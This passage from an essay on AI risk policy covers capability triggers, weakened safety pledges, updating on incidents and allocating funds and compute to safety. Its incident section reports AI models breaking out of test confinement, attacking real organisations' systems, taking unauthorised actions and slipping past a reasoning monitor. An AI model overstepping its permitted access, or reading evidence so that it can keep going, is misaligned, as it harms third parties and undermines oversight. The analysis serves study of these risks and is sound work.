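One of the thresholds for ASL-3 was the ability to give substantial help to someone with basic scientific training who wanted to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which included stronger security against theft of the model and filters to block help with such weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models had reached the threshold. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had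 reached it.

That was a sensible use of the cost-loss rule. The filters would refuse some harmless questions from biologists and the security would slow some staff down, but the company could remove both if better tests showed they were unnecessary. Waiting for proof would have meant running the risk during the months when the company knew least. Still, because no test can show that a risk is zero, "we can't rule it out" is a loose standard unless the company also says which result would let it rule the danger out.

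OpenAI met the same problem with computer attacks. Its framework rates a model "Critical" if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only the goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model's early test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out this level, so it tested the safeguards harder. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI then released the model as its first to reach the threshold. Evidently, OpenAI will release a Critical model if it considers the safeguards good enough.

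Outside testers found a large jump in ability. The security firm Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the firm's hard challenges, compared with 17% for its predecessor, though neither solved any in the top category. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has models attack simulated company networks. Earlier in 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these simulations, a 32-step attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest network in every completed run, and said that this supported the Critical rating.

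Nobody was defending the simulated network, whereas real companies have people watching for intruders. The models also ran without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave them more access at the start than the institute intended. So the tests support the rating but don't quite show what the definition requires. That is good enough for a trigger, because a trigger is supposed to go off early.

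### Who can change the trigger

Both companies wrote their own thresholds, and either can rewrite them. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that no longer committed it to pause unilaterally. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

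*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that one executive saw no sense in unilateral promises "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred a flexible policy to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

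The argument about competitors is coherent, since one company pausing alone may reduce the risk very little. Amodei made a similar case later in the year when he called for companies to slow down together. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. The mast is an odd image for the board member to choose. Odysseus had his crew tie him up because he expected to change his mind when he heard the Sirens, and a company with a rival about to overtake it is in much the same position.

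Nothing in these reasons suggests that the danger had shrunk. That is the important difference from the DNA rules, which NIH relaxed because the laboratory strain had turned out to be harmless. Frequent revision isn't a fault in itself, since a rule that nobody could revise would have kept biologists working behind airlocks for decades. Anthropic had revised its new policy three more times by 26 May, according to its own list of the changes in each version.

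The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a published safety plan, regular risk reports and outside review. METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support the section's claim that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research. The public learns more from a review like that than from a promise. But a bad review doesn't stop the training of the next model, whereas the old pledge would have stopped it if Anthropic had kept it.

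On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". It reads, in part, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. They objected to the change in the policy, and to the company telling investors that each version of Claude helps build the next while warning the public about self-improving AI. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that they also accused the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

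The accusation about the pledge is accurate, but the statement is much weaker as a judgement of how safe the company is. It doesn't compare Anthropic with other companies, and it isn't a technical test of the models, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes. The signatories ranged from people who want to slow AI down to Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of speeding it up, so they can't all have wanted the pledge back for the same reason.

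The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

Laws can make it harder for developers to loosen their safety rules while still allowing changes. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a justification when they make any important change to their safety framework. A legislature could go further and delay looser rules for some months while outsiders examine the reasons, but let tighter rules apply at once. The delay would do little harm to a company with good evidence for its change.

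### Updating on an incident

A trigger sets the response to one foreseen event. For everything else, people have to revise their estimate of the risk, and a standard way to do that is with odds.

Someone who puts the risk at 5% is giving odds of 1 to 19 that the danger is real. An event that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't doubles those odds to 2 to 19, which is 2 chances in 21, or about 9.5%. The size of the change depends on how many times more likely the event is if the danger is real, not on how frightening the event is.

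| How much likelier the event is if the danger is real | A 5% estimate becomes |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 2.6% |
| 1.2 times | 5.9% |
| Twice | 9.5% |
| Three times | 13.6% |
| Ten times | 34.5% |

The method also requires people to update when nothing happens. Suppose she had put the probability of such an event within a year at 60% if the danger is real and 30% if it isn't. If the year passes without one, she multiplies her odds by 40/70, which lowers her estimate from 5% to about 2.9%. Someone who raises his estimate after every incident but never lowers it after a quiet period isn't learning from the evidence.

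It's best to choose the 60% and the 30% before an incident. Afterwards, worried people tend to conclude that it was just what they had expected, and calm people tend to conclude that it would have happened anyway.

### Bad engineering or bad behaviour

The incidents of 2026 are a hard case for this method because people disagreed about what had happened. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. Anthropic had looked for such cases after OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a sealed test and reached Hugging Face.

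Anthropic first thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting an AI system to act as its makers intend). By September it had changed its mind and found a fourth case. It said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had rerun the model from points in the records with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the task, no attempt to hide anything and no cooperation between models.

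Others, including the Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, blamed the engineering. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called it a problem in the supply chain for tests, since one outside partner had built all four. The two sceptics in Breakthrough Journal point out that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, set its agents impossible tasks and confined them badly, and that training had rewarded cheating that nobody noticed. They compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something breaks, and see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in the products companies sell.

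The open connection explains how the models reached other people's computers, but not why they carried on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. The Breakthrough writers' own account, in which training teaches a model to do things its makers didn't want, is close to what many researchers mean by misalignment. Their argument about the products is better supported, because Anthropic found that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three main incidents.

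Here "the danger is real" means that today's methods would fail to keep a much more capable AI under control. A reader who blames the engineering might say that incidents like these had a 60% chance if the danger is real and a 50% chance if it isn't, since badly sealed hacking tests will go wrong in either case. That would raise a 5% estimate of the danger to 5.9%. A reader who sees misalignment might say 60% and 20%, which would raise it to 13.6%. These figures are invented, but they show that the gap between the two readers' estimates can be modest. Of the three invented measures that illustrated the cost-loss rule, measure B is the best choice at either estimate.

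Anthropic's four cases all came from one partner's tests and the same kind of error, in models from one company, so after the first case the other three were much less surprising. It would therefore be a mistake to double the odds once for each case, which would raise a 5% probability to 46%.

Later evidence is mixed. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the set-up was a simulation. The trend at OpenAI may be the opposite, since UK AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Anthropic also found that a monitor designed to read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident,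 because the reasoning would have convinced the monitor that nothing real was at stake.

The change of diagnosis matters for writing triggers. A rule that says "tighten the tests if a model proves to be misaligned" would have delayed action from July to September, and the company would have decided whether its own model was misaligned. A rule that says "stop the tests if a model enters a system outside them without permission" can be applied without knowing what the model believed. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs that models might have got onto the internet.

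### Waiting for a fire alarm

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that if AI becomes truly dangerous, no event will make this obvious and lead everyone to act, though many people expect one. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. Each student saw the others sitting calmly and took that as a sign that nothing was wrong.

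In a passage that Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes, Yudkowsky says that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is. An alarm works because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thought there would be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, so people who wait until concern is respectable would wait too long.

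Katja Grace (2021), who also runs the surveys of AI researchers, replied in *Beyond fire alarms*. She agreed that people are less cautious in front of others, but thought fear of embarrassment was only part of the reason. She also disputed Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms, arguing that people often ignore them. In one experiment, participants went on filling in questionnaires while an alarm rang. If alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky described, the lack of one for AI matters much less than he claimed, and people can start to act by other means.

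He has been right about the milestones. The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of something that might have served as an alarm. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, and most people carried on as before. The same happened with chess, Go and the creation of art.

But concern about AI has become fairly respectable anyway, which fits Grace's view better. The extinction statement of 2023, the petition by employees of AI companies and Amodei's call for a slowdown all came without any agreed signal. In July, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the fire alarms were already sounding. He was announcing an index showing that companies had weakened their safety promises, so by his own account people were hearing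 the warnings and not acting on them.

A trigger can supply some of what Yudkowsky thought was missing, because people who agreed on the response beforehand don't have to watch how others react before acting. But it still needs someone whose job is to act on it. In 1976 the government's good system for spotting side effects of the swine flu vaccine found the nerve disorder within weeks. David Sencer, the CDC director, then telephoned the assistant health secretary, who happened to be having lunch at the White House, with the health secretary at another table. A few minutes later they walked down the hall and asked the president to stop the vaccinations.

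## Dividing money, people and compute among priorities

A trigger helps an institution decide when to act on a single danger, but most institutions face several at once. A health agency that vaccinates a whole country against one flu has fewer nurses and less money for measles. The donors, researchers and companies who might work on AI also have to choose which danger gets the next dollar, person or hour of computing time, and often it shouldn't be the largest one.

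### Importance and the next dollar

Many organisations rank risks by multiplying how likely a harm is by how bad it would be. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the international standard ISO 31000 recommends ranking risks this way, then dividing effort in proportion to the expected harm.

That ranking leaves out what the effort would achieve. Philanthropists who want to do as much good as possible with each dollar therefore use a method known as importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem people would solve if they increased the resources spent on it by a given percentage. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one more dollar represents, which is greater when few people work on the problem. Multiplying them gives

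good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

The terms in the middle cancel, leaving the marginal value, which is the good done by the next dollar.

Suppose two disasters would be equally bad. Disaster A has a 10% chance of happening, and the world spends $2 billion a year to prevent it. Disaster B has a 1% chance and gets $20 million a year. For both, 1% more spending removes 0.02% of the danger. (The figures are invented.) A donor has $1 million to give.

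| | Disaster A | Disaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 10% | 1% |
| Yearly spending on prevention | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.05% | 5% |
| Share of the danger removed | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Fall in the chance of disaster | 0.0001 points | 0.001 points |

The money does ten times as much good on B, although A is ten times as likely. B's advantage shrinks as it receives more money and disappears once it gets $200 million a year. The donor can therefore consistently hold that A is the bigger problem and should get most of the money, but that the next dollar should go to B.

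Under these assumptions, the best budget for each danger is proportional to its expected harm times its tractability. ISO's advice to follow expected harm alone leads to the same budgets only if every danger responds equally well to money.

The method can wrongly favour a problem that gets little money because everyone who looked at it found nothing useful to do. It also assumes that each 1% of extra spending achieves the same amount, which is least plausible for tiny fields, where the first few grants may achieve nothing until somebody has built a competent team. And people usually enter positive numbers in the formula, although some well-meant work does harm.

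### What AI researchers thought in 2016

AI researchers seem to have considered the danger important but work on it a low priority. In their 2016 survey, Grace's team asked researchers about Stuart Russell's argument that with very advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". According to Scott Alexander's review of the answers on Slate Star Codex, 70% thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 5% put it among the most important in the field. When asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in AI, 63% said less or much less valuable, and only about 8% said more.

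Alexander found this odd. By multiplying the shares who held each belief, he estimated that about 14% of researchers thought AI might come soon, might then quickly become far more intelligent than people, and might have dangerous goals. Only a third as many called the problem one of the field's most important. The estimate is rough because he had no data on individuals and had to assume that the beliefs were independent. "Soon" also meant only a 10% chance within ten years. Someone who held the weakest version of all three beliefs would put the chance of a sudden leap to superintelligence within about a decade at around 5%. But 5% is high for something that might kill everyone, so it is still unclear why so few researchers called the problem one of the most important.

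He suggested that researchers might believe the danger was real but think early work would help little, or that they might not have followed their beliefs to the conclusion. In the second case, he compared them to people who agree that feeding the poor matters more than luxuries but keep buying luxuries because giving the money away would take a lot of effort and look weird.

### Testing the explanations against 2023

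Researchers took Russell's problem more seriously in 2023 than in 2016. Grace and colleagues report that 41% called it very important, up from 34%, and 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. Respondents still didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems.

If researchers in 2016 thought it was too early to give AI safety research more priority, their support for doing so should have grown as the expected date of very capable AI got closer. The surveys allow a rough test, because each asked whether society should give this research more priority than it does now. The middle column shows when respondents thought there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

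| Survey | Even chance of such AI by | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 70% |

Between 2016 and 2022 the expected date barely moved, but support for safety research rose by 19 points. Over the next 14 months the expected date moved 13 years earlier, and support rose by two points. Different people answered each time, and only 167 and 263 people answered the question in the two earlier surveys, so small changes mean little. But the large changes don't fit the idea that researchers were waiting for the danger to come closer before supporting safety research.

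A better version of the "too early" explanation is that researchers had nothing to experiment on in 2016 but had large language models by 2022. That would explain why they came to want more safety research even though their forecast date for advanced AI had not changed.

The charge that researchers didn't act on their beliefs is harder to test. In the survey, 70% said society should do more, which is easy to say, but they weren't asked whether they would change their own work. They may also have had a good reason not to, since 57% of them in 2023 thought Russell's problem was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. A researcher can consistently believe that a problem is very important and very hard, and that her own next year is better spent on something else.

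That reasoning leaves out how neglected the problem was. In 2015 the two best-known institutes working on it had about $1 million a year each, so one more good researcher would have been a large addition. Nobody asked the respondents how many people they thought were already working on it. Researchers could still check the less flattering explanation by comparing the respondents' answers with the papers they wrote over the next few years.

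### A funder that changed its ranking

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, applied the three criteria explicitly. In 2015 it ranked biosecurity, which includes preventing pandemics, first among the global catastrophic risks it might work on. It treated AI as one of several other candidates and added about $1.2 million to the research grants that Elon Musk was funding.

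A year later its head, Holden Karnofsky, made AI a major priority. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution had, that very few people worked on the risks, and that more people could do useful work on them. In 2025, the year the organization changed its name to Coefficient Giving, its published AI safety grants came to about $400 million, more than 300 times its contribution in 2015.

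By its own method, this growth should have made each extra dollar less valuable. The field had about $12 million in 2015, counting all of Musk's $10 million gift, and philanthropists gave it about $550 million in 2025. If 1% more spending still removes the same share of the danger, an extra dollar in 2025 achieved about a forty-fifth of what it did in 2015. To make up for that, the danger would have to look much larger or the work would have to be much more productive. The median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in both 2016 and 2023, so researchers' view of how large the danger is hardly changed. The work has probably become more productive, since researchers now have capable systems to study, but a 45-fold improvement would be a lot to claim.

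The decline doesn't mean Coefficient Giving is spending too much on AI risk. A dollar spent on it today can do far less good than one did ten years ago and still do more than a dollar spent on pandemics or malaria. Donors should make that second comparison, and the decline is a reason to repeat it every year.

The method can miss the possibility that a grant does harm, as one of Open Philanthropy's early grants illustrates. In 2017 it gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI later became one of the companies advancing AI capabilities fastest. It might have done so without the grant, and having a safety-minded director may have improved some decisions. But when a grant might speed up the danger, the tractability estimate has to allow for negative values.

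Another weakness is the field's dependence on one donor. Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the philanthropic money in 2025, so if its ranking of priorities is wrong, most of that money goes to the wrong ones.

### Asking 272 experts

A funder that doesn't trust its own judgement can consult a large group of experts. In the second half of 2025, researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks, and published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

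The experts rated only risks they knew about. For each one they spread 100 points of probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, then that they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures | Fall in points |
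|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 |
| Power concentrating in a few hands | 18% | 11% | 7 |
| AI with goals its makers didn't intend | 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Companies or countries racing one another | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |

The exact order in the first column means little, because the five risks with the highest average severity, out of 24, all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. These five include false information but not misaligned AI.

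The last column is a better guide to where the next dollar should go. Racing has the lowest chance of catastrophe in the table, but pragmatic measures remove more than half of that chance, which ties for the largest fall. A government would therefore rank racing last by the size of the risk but first or second by how much the risk falls.

The researchers warn against reading too much into the falls. A large risk has more room to fall than a small one, and their design can't separate this effect from experts thinking the risk is easier to reduce. They deliberately kept the description of the measures short, so experts may have imagined quite different ones, and nobody estimated what the measures would cost. They say the study ranks the risks by perceived danger and doesn't assess tractability. A funder would need to know how much of the ten-point fall a particular law or research programme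 would produce, and at what cost.

The experts also chose the three risks that worried them most, this time from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with 27%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it had ranked twentieth for severity. The researchers suggest that some risks outside an expert's own field may be more vivid, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't capture. So the same people can produce different priority lists depending on the question.

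### Experts who rated tractability

In the 2025 *Expert Survey*, 53 experts rated 105 areas of technical safety and security research on importance and on how easy it is to make progress. Areas that would give early warning scored highest, including tests of whether models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks or can deceive people, research into how new abilities emerge as models grow, and better oversight of AI agents.

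These are sensible choices, but the experts didn't rate how neglected each area was. The largest AI companies now routinely test for dangerous capabilities, so a donor who follows the ranking could end up paying for work that would happen anyway. An area that ranked thirtieth but has only five researchers worldwide might be a better use of the next grant. Also, few of the 53 experts can know more than a handful of the 105 areas well.

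### Where safety leaders want more money

In February 2026 the organisers of a private summit on existential risk asked their guests, leading figures in AI safety, whether the field should put more or fewer resources into each kind of risk. Guests answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published.

The guests wanted the largest increase, at +0.78, in work on the danger that people use AI to seize power permanently, for example by setting up a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Of 59 guests, 43 wanted more or much more of this work. Work on AI systems taking over by themselves scored −0.14, a slight preference for less. The guests still feared AI takeover, with a median risk estimate of 25%, but many thought it already got a good share of the attention and that seizure of power by people got too little.

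Respondents could choose up to three kinds of work to expand, and they most often chose advocacy, policy and campaigns aimed at companies. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Guests who wrote essays for the meeting broadly agreed that the field is shorter of skilled people than of money. If they're right, a donor with $10 million may do more good by training or recruiting people than by giving more grants to existing researchers.

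Guests who expected AI to be able to do almost all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on AI takeover, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. In this group, priorities varied with expected timelines, which fits the "too early" explanation of the 2016 answers.

One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who mostly shared a set of views, promoted essays arguing that seizure of power by humans deserved priority, and then polled the guests on that question. The organisers replied that the guests' own votes had moved those essays up the reading list, and that many guests probably answered before reading them. The critic's other complaint, that guests may have understood "more" differently, is harder to answer. Some may have taken it to mean that the whole field should grow, while others assumed a fixed budget. On the second reading, the result of −0.14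 shows only that guests felt obliged to cut something.

### Promises of compute

The scarce resource inside AI companies is compute, which they can use to serve customers, build better models or make their models safer. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem of controlling superintelligence over the next four years. Less than a year later, both leaders of the team working on this problem, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike said his team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and never came close to providing the 20%.

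The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of whatever it would have later. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of its 2023 compute is 2.5% of what it has three years later.

In 2024 Bengio, Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. A third of that training spending would have been nearly $1.4 billion, about two and a half times what all philanthropists gave to AI safety that year. By comparison, Anthropic's own one-week estimate of the safety share was about 6%.

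A fixed share for safety research is easy to remember and to campaign for, but a third is no more likely to be right than a fifth or a half. It also gives companies a reason to relabel their work. Research that makes a model follow instructions better can count as safety or as capability, so a company that has to reach 33% will classify much of its existing work as safety. The White House accord of September 2026 avoids this problem by setting no share for safety research, as Gan points out.

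Outsiders have tried to measure the balance by counting publications. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a researcher had a language model judge from titles which of 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind were about safety. The method is quick and anybody can repeat it. But DeepMind's list of papers isn't comparable with the posts that the other companies chose for their websites, as the researcher acknowledges. More importantly, counting publications doesn't measure spending. A safety paper that used a few hundred dollars of compute counts as much as a publication about a training run that used a hundred million.

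### Who should give up the compute

If safety research gets more compute, customers or capability research must get less. In a November 2026 paper, Gan considers which should be cut. He imagines a company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The rest of the scenario is the same as in his paper on pauses, with 18 months of development at full speed and a 75% chance of losing control on the way.

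He then lets a regulator take compute from customers until they have lost services worth about two months' average use over that period. If the regulator spreads this evenly over the 18 months, the safety share rises from 5% to 14.8% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The same loss to customers reduces the risk more if it comes early. In the best plan, safety research starts with more than a third of all the compute and drops back to 5% about halfway through the development, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. What researchers learn early protects people for the rest of the development. Customers also lose less when safety research takes a large share early, because the company has less compute then and the models are weaker.

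Cutting the risk from 75% to 51% nearly doubles the chance of getting through safely, from 25% to 49%. A similar plan would cut a starting risk of 5% by 2.4 points, to 2.6%. That removes about a third of the risk in the first case and about half in the second, so whether the plan is worthwhile doesn't depend on accepting the 75% estimate. Customers would give up about two months of average service over those 18 months, a small loss by the measures used earlier for a slowdown.

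Moving a percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the finished AI by about three days. It removes 25% more danger than moving a point from customers, because safety researchers have longer to learn before each new level of capability. But customers then wait longer for the best model and for the compute that capability research will free up when development ends. If customers can use all of that compute at once, the delay is a large loss and the compute for safety should all come from their share. If they can use none of it, some should come from capability research as well.

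The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how much compute already goes to capability research, since a company that spends most of its compute there is delayed less by each percentage point it gives up. If the share is above 64%, capability research is a better source than serving customers, however much compute customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from slowing capability work. His figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the true research share could be below 64%, but the evidence fairly clearly favors taking the compute from capability research.

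### What the 51% rests on

The model's results are only as reliable as its inputs. The 75% and the productivity of safety research again come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan assumes that half of what safety researchers learn needs no compute of their own, and that doubling their compute speeds up their learning by about a fifth. He also assumes that the danger ends when the development does, because an AI that is still under control at that point could help to control its successors.

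Two of his own checks show how much the plan's benefit depends on his assumptions. If safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying danger is unchanged, the risk at full speed is 98%, and the even version of the plan lowers it by only about one percentage point. If the danger from the finished AI continues instead of ending, the risk is nearly 100% at full speed and still 99% with the plan. Moving compute to safety helps a great deal under his main assumptions but very little under these worse ones, where much larger sacrifices or a halt would be needed.

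The model includes one company and a regulator who can see what each chip is doing. It represents the company's rival only as a deadline. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training an AI model or running one, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud and fake images. The full argument has two premises. The first is that attention to extinction reduces the attention, money or political effort for present harms, and the second is that this loss outweighs what the work on extinction achieves. If both are true, people should talk less about extinction.

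The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about displacement in three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants in all groups were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

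This is the best direct evidence, and it counts against the argument. But reading a few headlines is little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Survey respondents can also be very concerned about every issue at once, while a senator's staff doesn't have time to work on every bill.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers also suggests that they don't see extinction and other harms from AI as rival concerns. In October of that year, a few months after the extinction statement, 86% of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of AI worsening inequality. Grace and colleagues also gave half of the respondents a definition of safety research that included work on bias in AI, and the other half one that didn't. The two groups wanted almost the same increase in priority for safety research. If researchers had thought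 of extinction and bias as rivals, including bias should have changed their answers. But the survey doesn't compare the same people before and after the debate about extinction took off, so it can't rule out that the debate had a small effect on their concern about other harms.

Money is different, because a dollar given to one cause can't go to another. Coefficient Giving's other large programmes include global health, pandemics and farm animals. If it had never taken an interest in AI, most of its $400 million would probably have gone to those causes rather than to work on biased hiring software. Work on extinction may well have displaced malaria nets, but critics usually complain that it displaces work on problems like biased hiring software.

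How much is lost by funding one cause over another depends on what the next dollar would do for each, so a supporter of work on present-day harms doesn't need to argue that one cause displaces the other. If a small grant to expose a faulty fraud-detection system would help thousands of people who have no other defender, that is a good reason to make the grant, whatever anyone thinks about extinction.

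The argument is strongest inside a company whose safety staff have a fixed amount of compute, because they have to choose between testing whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves and testing whether it helps people make a virus. But the company sets that limit. In Gan's imaginary company, safety research starts with 5% of the compute, and the company could give it more from the other 95%.

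## Warning people without causing panic or false calm

How much people will give up to avoid a danger depends on what they have been told about it. A warning can frighten people into a bad decision, but softening it can leave them calm when they should act. House Speaker Mike Johnson worried about panic when he responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Emergency planners have worried about panic for decades, and sociologists have compared that fear with how people behave in floods, fires and air raids.

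### What people do in disasters

In this research, "panic" means wild flight or hysterical collapse, in which people stop thinking and look after only themselves. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in the United States, spent most of his career looking for it. Clarke (2002) quotes him in *Panic* as saying that nearly 700 field studies had turned up only "a very few marginal instances". Clarke also describes a 1977 fire at a Kentucky supper club in which 165 people died. The guests lined up calmly at the exits. Some screamed and pushed once the smoke and flames reached them, but they didn't attack one another to get out. Clarke thinks more guests would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner.

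Officials usually have more trouble getting people to leave than preventing panic. As Hurricane Carla approached Texas and Louisiana in 1961, more than half a million people left the coast, by far the largest evacuation in recent American history at the time. Yet *Images of Disaster Behavior* (Quarantelli and Dynes, 1971) reports that most residents never left their own area, although more than half had over four days' warning. About 35% stayed in their own homes.

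People do sometimes flee in panic. Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, says this takes a sudden, direct threat to life in a small space, a way out that is still open, and nobody nearby who can help, as can happen in a nightclub fire. A warning about what AI might do in five years is far from meeting those conditions.

This research counts against withholding information for fear of causing panic, but it doesn't show that warnings can't cause an overreaction. A country can respond far more strongly than a risk warrants without anyone panicking. The officials who launched the swine flu programme in 1976, for example, were calm throughout.

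Officials have repeatedly withheld information for fear of causing panic. During the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, Clarke writes, the utility's representatives didn't tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the situation was, because they wanted to limit panic. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) reviewed 21 sources and found that belief in public panic leads emergency services to restrict information and postpone warnings. But 13 of those sources are theoretical, and only one compared responders who believe such myths with those who don't. So the evidence that crowds seldom panic is much better than the evidence about how much harm the fear of panic has done.

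Withholding information can also backfire. According to *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/Nuclear Incident*, people may refuse to cooperate with emergency workers who don't explain their actions, and this would create the disorder that the authorities feared. Clarke gives the example of the US Army, which promised that destroying its chemical weapons would release nothing. When mustard gas and sarin escaped, the Army said there had been no danger, and many people stopped believing the Army.

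### When the probability stops mattering

Warnings can also go wrong less obviously, because frightened people give too little weight to how likely the danger is. Cass Sunstein calls this "probability neglect". *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a short, painful electric shock. Sunstein also asked 83 law students in Chicago what they would pay to remove a risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. Some were told only that the risk was cancer, while others read a gruesome description of the disease. The table gives medians for the first experiment and means for the second.

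| Outcome | Paid to avoid the smaller risk | Paid to avoid the larger risk | Rise in the risk | Rise in the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
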